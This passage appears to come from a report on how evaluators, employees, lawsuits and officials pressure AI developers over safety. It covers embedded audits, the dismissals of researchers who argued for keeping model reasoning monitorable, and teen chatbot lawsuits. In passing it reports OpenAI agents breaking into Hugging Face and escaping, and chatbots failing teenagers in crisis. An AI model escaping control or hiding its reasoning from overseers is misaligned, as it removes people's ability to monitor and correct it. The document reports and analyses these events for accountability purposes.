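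| Comment on limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

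The other three arrangements differ widely. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to check its models for misalignment. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who publishes as thezvi, writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

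Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they do not meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio quotes both in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

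The two steps probably have different causes. Altman made his pledge on the day of Amodei's essay, so a rival's example is the most likely cause. When OpenAI signed the agreements two months later, it cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had voluntarily agreed on September 29 to independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reads this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and notes that California sued the company in the same week. The accord can't explain the pledge, which came 17 days earlier, but it may help explain why OpenAI delivered less than Altman pledged, since a company can commission an independent assessment without giving anyone an employee's access.

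By early December the programmes had produced promises and working arrangements but few results. Transluce announced its six-week pilot on November 13, so it will run until at least Christmas, and Apollo's four-month programme will not end before March 2027. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with its embedded evaluators.

In a separate project, more access allowed METR to estimate how fast Anthropic was developing AI. METR used internal data and interviews with staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's listing, it reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive was calling for a slower pace, though some investors may have liked it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic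 co-founder, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details would have shown competitors how to go faster.

### Auditors who need an invitation

In all these cases except Gender Shades, the auditors depended on the company for access. An auditor has a reason to soften a harsh report if it might end the relationship, even if the company isn't paying for the audit. METR is in a stronger financial position than most, with commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026, according to its funding update. But it still needs OpenAI's permission to see the company's training records.

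A company that chooses which employees an auditor interviews can hide a problem without lying. Suppose that 10 of a developer's 500 researchers know about a serious failure, and that an auditor interviews 25 people. The auditor has about a 40% chance of meeting at least one of the ten if the auditor picks the 25 at random, and no chance if the company picks them and leaves those ten out. Even the employees a company approves may say little, particularly since OpenAI dismissed researchers who had dealt with METR.

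Developers also have serious reasons to restrict access. The Straits Times reports that they worry evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor. METR has disclosed two security incidents from 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with an employee's access to several developers would attract anyone who wanted to steal from all of them.

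*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) described the problem in January, before any of these agreements. Developers usually granted access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of a review. The paper proposes standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but the four assessors still work under very different terms.

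Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit can prove. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and examine risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. METR's terms at Anthropic seem closer to level 2 than Apollo's at OpenAI, because METR can look beyond a set of claims agreed in advance.

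Financial conflicts of interest are harder to fix. An auditor paid by the company it audits could lose a customer by reporting unwelcome findings, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. This nonprofit would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits, although the proposed body would also constrain them because it could shut them out of that market.

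None of this requires a developer to admit an auditor. The paper suggests that governments could require audits of the companies from which they buy AI, and that insurers could clarify whether they cover AI risks, which would give developers a financial reason to seek audits. Amodei went further in November by making embedded evaluators one of his five principles for legislation. Under such a law, a developer could no longer end an awkward investigation by withdrawing its invitation, but it could still influence the result if the law let it choose the evaluators.

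## Employees as the link between critics and managers

Even an evaluator who works on site at an AI developer learns much of what matters from the staff. Employees also take outside criticism to their managers.

Managers find employees harder to ignore than campaigners, mainly because good researchers are scarce and can leave. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's observation that activism among AI workers had benefited from a shared culture and from the bargaining power of being few and in high demand. A threat to leave raises D, the damage from refusing. In the earlier example, the managers refused a launch delay that would cost $500 million, because conceding would avoid only $40 million in expected damage from the campaign. Suppose refusing also brought a 60% chance of a walkout that would cost $1 billion, and conceding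 removed that chance. Conceding would then avoid $640 million in expected damage, $600 million of it from the walkout, and the managers should accept the delay if they expected further demands to cost less than $140 million.

Employees also know which accusations are true. Someone reading a system card can't tell whether the company ran a test carefully, but employees can ask the colleague who ran it. Many employees joined because the company promised to develop AI safely, and they may take a charge of recklessness more seriously than people who came only for the pay.

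### From a leak to a staff meeting

Pressure through employees often works in a loop. An employee tells a reporter a fact that the company has kept quiet. The story reaches colleagues on other teams, who may have known no more than the public. They discuss it in group chats and confront managers at staff meetings, where a vague answer is risky because some of the audience can check it. The managers' answers then reach reporters, and more people can hold the company to them.

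Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, followed this pattern in 2018. Employees objected on internal forums, reporters learned of the contract, and thousands of staff signed a letter asking Google to withdraw. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told employees it would not renew the contract, and soon published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025.

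Reis saw signs that workers had since resisted military work less. When Google and Amazon employees objected to a cloud contract with Israel, they published their letter anonymously. Google kept the contract, and in 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins protesting the contract.

In June 2024, weeks after the reports on OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, but the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. The signatories wanted companies to let staff criticise them over risks, set up an anonymous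 channel for concerns, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

No leading developer appears to have accepted the letter's whole list. Legislators took up part of it the following year, when California passed protections for some AI employees and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill. The letter described the legal gap that both measures tried to narrow, but that alone doesn't show that it led to the California law or the federal bill.

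### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day. The employees wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

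The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. After working with staff on the letter, Encode criticised Anthropic's draft bill.

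OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. The same day, Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

The endorsements required almost nothing of the companies, because the signatories had made their request to the government, not to their employers. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi admired the careful wording, which let people sign without agreeing on how serious the danger was or when to act. The signatories' personal comments on the letter's website show how widely their views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Danny Sawyer of Google thought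 that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, so it is weak evidence of pressure on him. It probably mattered more to junior staff, because an Anthropic researcher who argued for a slower pace could afterwards point to Amodei's signature. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another developer, Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

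### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". He also said that executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private.

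Coxon resigned from Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said this showed he had nothing to gain by exaggerating the power of Anthropic's technology, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

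The posts were familiar to staff inside the companies. "Jacob took the group chat public," an Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times. The article drew on a dozen employees of several AI companies, six of whom said workers were now urging top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards.

Some employees spoke publicly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he feared that AI would kill everyone.

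Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. Coxon's first post had 169 million views after five days, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. These figures come from the blogger paddo (2026), who argues in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's posts spread because people still inside the companies confirmed them. Their confirmation makes Coxon's account more credible, but it may explain less of the attention than paddo thinks. The posts also followed a summer of incidents involving escaped agents, and an audience that large would itself have prompted colleagues to reply.

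Executives responded within days. Altman told an employee meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On September 12 Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, paddo reports.

### What the resignation may have caused

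Neither chief executive got the idea of slowing down from Coxon, since Amodei had signed the July letter and Altman had raised the possibility on the day the letter came out. OpenAI had paused some training in August, and Anthropic had disclosed its own pause a week before Coxon left. Amodei's essay was 3,800 words long and included a three-step plan, so he may well have started it before the resignation.

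Coxon more plausibly affected the timing and the tone. Workers reportedly lobbied executives after his posts, which is evidence that his resignation could have influenced the executives' decisions through employees. But the sources were anonymous employees, some of whom may have wanted their campaign to look effective. Amodei's CNN remark shows that he felt he had to answer Coxon, though he might have spoken anyway.

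The executives also accepted less than Coxon wanted. He had suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Altman's offer depended on rivals doing the same, but people familiar with the matter told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together. A promise commits a company to little if the company thinks it may be unable to keep it lawfully. OpenAI's next reported pause followed another escape by one of its agents on September 20, and no published account links the pause to the staff's demands.

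Coxon's resignation shows how an outside investigation can influence an employee of another company. On August 26, METR and its colleagues published their report on the Hugging Face break-in. The report shocked Coxon, and he resigned 13 days later. But he also described his decision as gradual and emotional, so the report was probably the last of several causes.

Senator Bernie Sanders said that he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). A week after the resignation, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

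### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the break-in. All three had argued that OpenAI should preserve monitorability, people's ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes before answering.

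The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni circulated it at OpenAI, helped write a similar one, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the article "confused".

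OpenAI then opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted chat app. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them. Greenblatt denies that he was The Information's source, and the researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

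The two sides still disagree about most of what matters.

| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Korbak and Balesni believe that it was their work on safety | Violations of clear policies on sensitive information, not safety concerns or speaking out |
| Contact with outsiders | Korbak says that talking to METR was his job; Balesni says that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets | Many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups |
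| Use of Signal | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang says that OpenAI gave this as the reason for her dismissal, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
| Explanation | None in writing | It keeps individual employment matters private |

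On October 8 the three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists these bodies. The researchers asked OpenAI to preserve monitorability and not to use their dismissal as a pretext for withdrawing from partnerships with outside auditors. OpenAI replied the next day that its inquiry had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, according to The Indian Express (2026). OpenAI did not say what the breach was, but it agreed that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

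Outsiders can't settle the question of motive. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting unreleased designs, and employees who believe they are acting for safety can still break its rules. But OpenAI has given the public no evidence to test its account against, and the researchers' accounts serve their own interests too.

The dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever the motive was. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. No independent survey of OpenAI's staff has confirmed this. Such fear would interrupt outside pressure at its first step, because reporters and auditors would learn less.

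In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, so the researchers' main fear, that it would abandon outside evaluation, did not come true. The dismissals may not explain the limits OpenAI placed on these evaluators, because Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, had already wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property during METR's investigation.

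The firings drew lawmakers' attention, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. As of early December, that attention does not seem to have led to a law or a published change in OpenAI's rules on contact with auditors.

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

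### What whistleblower law covers

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI, but Grassley's Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would create one. He tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The table compares the bill with the laws already in force in California and the European Union.

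| | Federal bill | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Pending | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| People protected | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and people who help them |
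| What they can report | Breaches of federal law on AI, security lapses that could let others steal the technology, and failure to respond to a specific danger | Breaches of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers arising from catastrophic risk | Breaches of EU law in listed areas |
| Whom they can tell | Federal authorities, Congress or a supervisor | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain managers and colleagues | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

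California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers less broadly than it may appear to. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators restricted who qualified and weakened safeguards in late amendments. An engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw outside their normal work may not be covered. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so an employee worried about a chatbot's effect on one vulnerable teenager would need to rely on other laws.

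None of the three was written for the situation Korbak describes. An outside auditor such as METR is not a public authority, so talking to one is not in itself a protected report under the American rules. Raising monitorability with OpenAI's managers could be protected under SB 53, but only if the employee had good reason to believe that losing it created a specific and substantial danger. Even then, OpenAI could defend a dismissal by proving that it would have fired the person anyway for mishandling information. The directive gives more protection for going public, but most staff who train frontier models work in the United States, where they may be unable to use it.

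A general warning like Coxon's fits these whistleblower laws poorly too, because he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law or ignoring a specific danger. He also resigned voluntarily, and the laws would not have compensated him for the shares he gave up.

Once a company is listed on a stock market, federal law also protects employees who report suspected securities fraud, even if only to a supervisor. This has applied at Anthropic since November, so a researcher who believed the company was misleading investors about its safety tests could report it with more protection than before. The misleading statement would still have to be material.

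### When employees weaken the pressure

Employees can also shield managers from criticism. Many own shares in the company, so a safety measure that costs the company money costs them too. Suppose an Anthropic researcher holds 50,000 shares, worth about $4.9 million at the first day's closing price. If a six-month pause in training cut the share price by 10%, the researcher would lose nearly $490,000. The prospect of that loss gives the researcher a financial motive to believe managers who call a pause unnecessary, though it may not change the researcher's mind about the danger.

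Loyalty can have the same effect, and may have done so when OpenAI's employees brought Altman back in 2023. Coxon thought that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He told Axios that the company sometimes seemed too afraid of OpenAI and China. Employees who think their company is more careful than its competitors may see outside criticism as helping a more reckless one.

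The most critical people are often the first to leave. Sharma, who led safeguards work at Anthropic, warned colleagues of a world in danger when he resigned, according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026). A resignation can bring brief publicity, but it leaves the company with one fewer critic in its meetings. It can also keep the remaining critics quiet. Suppose ten researchers share a concern. One will raise it alone, another will speak up once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on, so all ten eventually speak. If the first leaves before raising it, the other nine stay silent even though they still share the concern.

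Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold their companies to their safety commitments. She acknowledged that AI workers might be wondering whether to leave too, but encouraged those who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage.

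## Customers, courts and public officials

When a researcher resigns over safety, an AI developer loses one employee. Customers can take away its revenue, courts can order it to pay damages or change a product, and public officials can fine it or stop buying from it.

### What boycotts cost in Washington

King found that boycotts hardly affect sales, but a boycotted company can still lose government contracts. In *Blacklisted Businesses*, McDonnell and Werner (2016) studied how politicians treated companies after 203 boycotts, each reported by at least one of six major American news outlets. After a boycott, politicians refunded almost twice as much of the company's campaign money, Congress invited it to fewer hearings, and government agencies awarded it fewer contracts. McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton that the lost contracts were worth about $167 million in a single quarter.

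Boycotts did more damage when they got more media coverage and when the public already considered the issue urgent. McDonnell thinks politicians fear for their reputations if voters can link them to a disgraced company. Most of the effect on campaign contributions came from Democrats, perhaps because voters already expect Republicans to be close to business.

Companies try to make up for the loss of access. In Brooks' *Q&A*, Werner explains that boycotted companies' official campaign contributions fell, while their chief executives and relatives at the same address gave more personally. The companies also turned to lobbying, which required much less disclosure. A boycott can therefore make a company's political influence harder to see without reducing it much.

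Officials might have avoided some of the boycotted companies anyway, since many had probably just had a scandal. Pressure from officials can also work against safety at AI developers. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's contract to punish the company for keeping restrictions in place.

### The ChatGPT boycott

That dispute contributed to the largest consumer campaign against an AI developer so far. In early 2026 a group called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT, at first because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political group supporting Donald Trump. The campaign grew quickly after February 27, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the government turned against Anthropic.

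The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% the next day, to almost four times the Friday level. But deleting the app does not cancel a subscription. The organisers claimed more than 1.5 million participants, but that figure included people who had only signed up or shared a post, so it doesn't measure lost customers either. Even if all 1.5 million had been users and had left, OpenAI would have lost about 0.2% of the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025. A fast-growing product can lose that many users without its published totals falling.

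OpenAI still made a concession within days. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company kept the contract but added terms against using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The change reached written policy, but it can't be attributed to customers alone because OpenAI's employees and many legal experts had also objected.

### Teenagers and chatbots

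Teenagers who use chatbots have no vote in the companies that make them, and many of their parents have never opened an account. Neither group can put much pressure on a developer by withholding business, so families have relied on lawsuits and on officials who can act for them.

Character.AI lets people chat with simulated characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that he had formed a deep relationship with its chatbots. Garcia alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when Setzer mentioned harming himself.

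Over the following year, Character.AI introduced a separate version for under-18s and a feature that gave parents information about their children's use, but it let teenagers keep chatting until it came under more pressure. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected minors. On October 28 a group of senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. Decrypt's *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* gives the deadline as November 25.

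Character.AI credited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents for its decision to ban teens from talking to its chatbots. This explanation makes the company look responsive, but it is consistent with the dates. The dates do not show how much the lawsuits, the FTC's order and the bill each contributed. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, also places the decision in the context of both litigation and pressure from regulators.

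Meta changed its rules faster after a press report. On August 14, 2025, Reuters revealed an internal document that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day. On August 25, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would have to answer for knowingly harming children. Four days later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers.

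OpenAI announced parental controls within about a week of being sued in late August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. It launched them on September 29, after the attorneys general reviewing its restructuring had also complained about its safeguards. In December more than 40 attorneys general asked 13 companies to take further measures, including outside audits, to stop chatbots from encouraging delusions.

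| Date | Company | Change | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Meta | Removes permission for romantic conversations with children | Written policy |
| August 2025 | Meta | Starts training chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | Daily practice |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Launches parental controls | Daily practice |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | Ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Daily practice |
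| December 2025 | OpenAI | Adds principles for under-18s to its rules for model behaviour | Written policy |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Begins estimating which ChatGPT users are minors | Daily practice |
| January 2026 | Meta | Announces a suspension of teenagers' access to its AI characters | Daily practice |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Launches ChatGPT for Teens | Daily practice |

All three companies changed their policies within six months of one another, so none of them can serve as a control. The lawsuits, the reporting and the officials' letters also overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. Together they very probably made a difference, because three competitors are unlikely to have independently chosen that autumn to restrict a popular product.

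One other case suggests that the type of legal claim affects how quickly a company responds. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, Disney sent Character.AI a letter in September 2025 demanding that it stop using Disney's copyrighted characters, and Character.AI said it had removed them. Disney's rights were clear, and removing a few characters was a minor change. Garcia had to persuade a court that a chatbot's maker could be liable for what happened to her son, and fully addressing her complaint meant giving up young customers.

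### Do the safeguards work?

The best test so far covers ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026. OpenAI automatically moves users to it if they report an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not verify ages and that parental controls work only if both parent and teenager opt in.

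Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. It concluded in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that the product posed an "unacceptable risk" to everyone under 18. Some protections worked. For example, the chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay and told a tester with dangerous symptoms of an eating disorder to inform their mother and see a pediatrician.

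The teen version of ChatGPT did worse than the older version at directing people in crisis to help. The testers wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. The older version gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases and the teen version in 23%, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The share of replies that mentioned a specific medical or mental health professional also fell, from 68% to 58%.

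In the main test, testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parental alerts arrived. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) adds that four alerts did arrive in other tests, all for accounts with longer histories. OpenAI said that alerts start only three hours after a parent links the accounts, but some of the test accounts were past that limit. OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical problem may have contributed to delays.

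The test was harsh in that some alerts might have come after a session ended, since OpenAI's staff review each flagged conversation and aim to notify parents within an hour. But a parent who links an account on the night of a crisis would get no warning for the first three hours, when it might be needed. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute, which makes a result this unfavourable to OpenAI more credible.

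The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that on March 30, 2026, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, that he died 23 days later, and that nobody warned them (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). No court has tested their account. OpenAI had offered parental controls for six months by then, but a parent who has not linked an account gets no alert, so better detection alone would not ensure that parents are warned.

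None of this measures the fifth rung, whether fewer young people come to harm. That would require data on what happens to teenagers after these conversations, and a comparison group. The effect of Character.AI's ban is hard to measure for the same reason, and also because teenagers kept out of one chatbot can move to another with fewer safeguards.

### From families to states

Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026. Google was a defendant because it had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders in 2024. The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the families won any safety measures or only money.

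The pressure continued after the settlements. The next day the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI and its founders, claiming they had marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. In May Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

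Lawsuits against OpenAI also multiplied. A California court combined 12 of them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the original request to combine them concerned deaths. The people who died were 16 to 48 years old, so restrictions for minors would have covered only some of them. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states and five groups of private plaintiffs sued on October 13 and 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Oregon sued on November 17, asking for at least $2.035 billion and stronger safeguards. Its complaint says that ChatGPT for Teens failed to alert parents, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

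The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. This lets a state sue under ordinary consumer protection law, without waiting for legislators to set a safety standard for chatbots, and use a company's own promises as evidence against it. A developer could reduce the risk of such a lawsuit by making its product safer or by promising less.

The sums are large enough to change the manager's calculation. If OpenAI's managers saw a 10% chance of paying what Oregon demands, the expected loss would be about $204 million, five times the $40 million that a concession was worth in the earlier example. But a new safeguard can't undo past harm, so it reduces the expected loss only if it prevents new claims, leads a state to settle for less or avoids a harsher order.

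Damages also deter a company less when it can't pay them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, with estimated assets of between $50 million and $100 million. A company that size stands to lose no more from a $2 billion claim than from a $200 million one, because either could take everything it has. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, but according to court papers, computing and staff costs caused its losses of $8 million to $9 million a month. Lawsuits may have hastened the bankruptcy of a company that was already losing money.

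The states also used their authority in Character.AI's bankruptcy, where a coalition of them objected on November 20 to the sale of users' data, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). They said the purchase contract did not bind the buyer to existing privacy policies or deletion requests. The company had more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million whose users had given an age below 18, and some chats described self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

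A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 2 with an offer of $24.7 million in cash plus other benefits, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The Character.AI Team (2026) promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that no minors' accounts or data would go to the buyer. The states may have won that exclusion, or it may already have been part of the deal. Adults' chats are still due to transfer if the court approves the sale at a hearing set for December 7 and 8. The buyer, which has not yet had to pay for the platform's safety standards, says it will maintain them.

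### Grok's sexualised images

xAI had shown before 2026 that it could ignore criticism. In August 2025 its video tool gained a "spicy" mode that produced nude clips of celebrities, and consumer groups asked officials to investigate. xAI kept the mode. In late December, users of X, the social network that xAI owned, found that its chatbot Grok would alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. xAI answered reporters with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies".

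| January 2026 | Authorities | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | French ministers report the images to prosecutors; India demands action within 72 hours | |
| 9 | | X limits Grok's image tool in posts to paying users |
| 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | |
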